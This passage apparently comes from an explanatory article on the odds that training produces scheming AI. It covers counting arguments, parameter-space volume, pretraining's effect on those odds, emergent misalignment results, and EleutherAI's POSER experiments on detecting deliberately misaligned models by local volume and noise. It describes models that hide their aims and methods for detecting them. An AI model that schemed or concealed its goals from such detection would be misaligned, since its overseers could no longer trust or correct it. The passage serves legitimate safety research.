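- The model has a separate place for its goal, which training can fill with any concept. Belrose and Pope think this unlikely, because keeping a network ready to pursue any goal is expensive and training usually produces more specialised solutions.

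The calculation is also the counting argument in another form. Suppose that all 2^50 pointers have the same length, so that no goal is simpler than another, and that nearly every concept would lead to scheming if it became the goal. The odds of scheming are again almost 2^50 to one if only one concept is an acceptable goal, and a thousand times lower if a thousand are. The result here comes entirely from treating all goals as equally likely, which is what Belrose and Pope objected to.

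Singular learning theory offers a way to compare models without assuming a separate goal. According to *Patterning* (2026), the learning coefficient determines which of several algorithms with equal loss the posterior favours. With a million examples, a coefficient 2.5 lower gives an algorithm an advantage of about 50 bits. To settle the question this way, researchers would need to estimate the coefficient to within a few units for models with billions of weights, and current methods are far less accurate than that.

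A strong preference for simple goals would also have odd consequences. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training should produce schemers with that goal, even if hydrogen never came up. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, partly because he doubts that we can ignore the route training takes. He adds that if training keeps replacing a model's goal with simpler ones, the model has less reason to scheme, because its present goal won't survive anyway.

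### Starting from a pretrained model

The volumes in these arguments are shares of a distribution over random weights. Developers of language models draw random weights only at the start of pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. They then train the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. This later training starts from the pretrained weights, so the share of the whole parameter space that schemers occupy no longer gives the odds that training produces one.

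Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample the exact posterior, and prefer a weaker hypothesis about whole regions. In their account, the random starting weights make training fair between distant regions, so the optimiser has to be fair only within each region. If every run starts from the same pretrained weights, nothing ensures fairness between regions. We could instead measure volumes under a narrow Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights, but the result would depend on the Gaussian's width, and training does not draw its starting weights from it.

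Pretraining also changes which behaviours are easy to reach. A model pretrained on a lot of text already has concepts of deception, honesty and its own training. Later training doesn't have to build them from random weights, so both a schemer and an honest assistant may be only a small change from the pretrained model.

Hubinger considers deceptive alignment, another name for scheming, unlikely in models trained only to predict text, and worries more about later training. One reason, from work with colleagues, is that "minimise prediction error" may be about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, in which case a schemer's goal would be almost no simpler. Carlsmith is not sure why minimising prediction error should be a much simpler goal than seeking reward.

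Further training can change a pretrained model's behaviour far beyond what the training examples cover. Betley and colleagues found that after training on deliberately insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in many other conditions, including reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved normally would also have fitted the code examples. The broader change presumably reflects what the model had learned in pretraining, which a prior over random weights leaves out. However, these models were openly malicious, whereas a schemer would hide its aims.

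Pretraining may also make behaviour harder to change. In 2024, *Language Models Resist Alignment* reported that when something disturbs a model, it tends to keep the patterns of its pretraining data and lose those of later training. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. The proposed explanation is that a disturbance damages a model's compression of a large dataset less than its compression of a small one. This explanation relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and the team had not tested it systematically over the whole of training. If the explanation is right, the same tendency could weaken a hidden goal that arises in later training as well as good behaviour that developers add then.

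### Measuring the volume around misaligned models

A model that plans strategically might be unusually sensitive to changes in its weights, which would make the local volume around it small. In 2025 EleutherAI tested whether local volume could reveal such models, using a benchmark called POSER that contains deliberately misaligned models. The aligned models included a "truth-teller" and a "genie", and the misaligned ones were "maximizers". The team estimated each model's local volume from 25 random directions in parameter space.

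The misaligned models changed slightly less than the aligned ones when the team disturbed their weights. This suggests that the regions around the misaligned models are slightly larger, the opposite of what the team had expected, but the difference was too unreliable to tell the two groups apart. Adding noise to the models' internal signals separated the groups much better, with strong noise changing the misaligned models' outputs more than those of the aligned models.

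The team also tried to use local volume to detect inputs on which a model behaves abnormally. Treating small volumes as suspicious scored 0.38 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the abnormal inputs tended to have larger volumes. A method based on the model's internal signals scored 0.76.

In separate experiments on small networks, EleutherAI had found that local volume did not predict learning well either. ReLU and GELU networks had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks grokked a modular arithmetic task. After these results, the group had no plans to pursue local volume further.

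The POSER test provides little evidence about how often ordinary training would produce a schemer, because researchers had trained the misaligned models to be misaligned. It also measured only the region of parameter space around individual models, using few directions. The odds depend on the total volume of all schemers compared with that of all other models that fit the data, and the test did not estimate either total.
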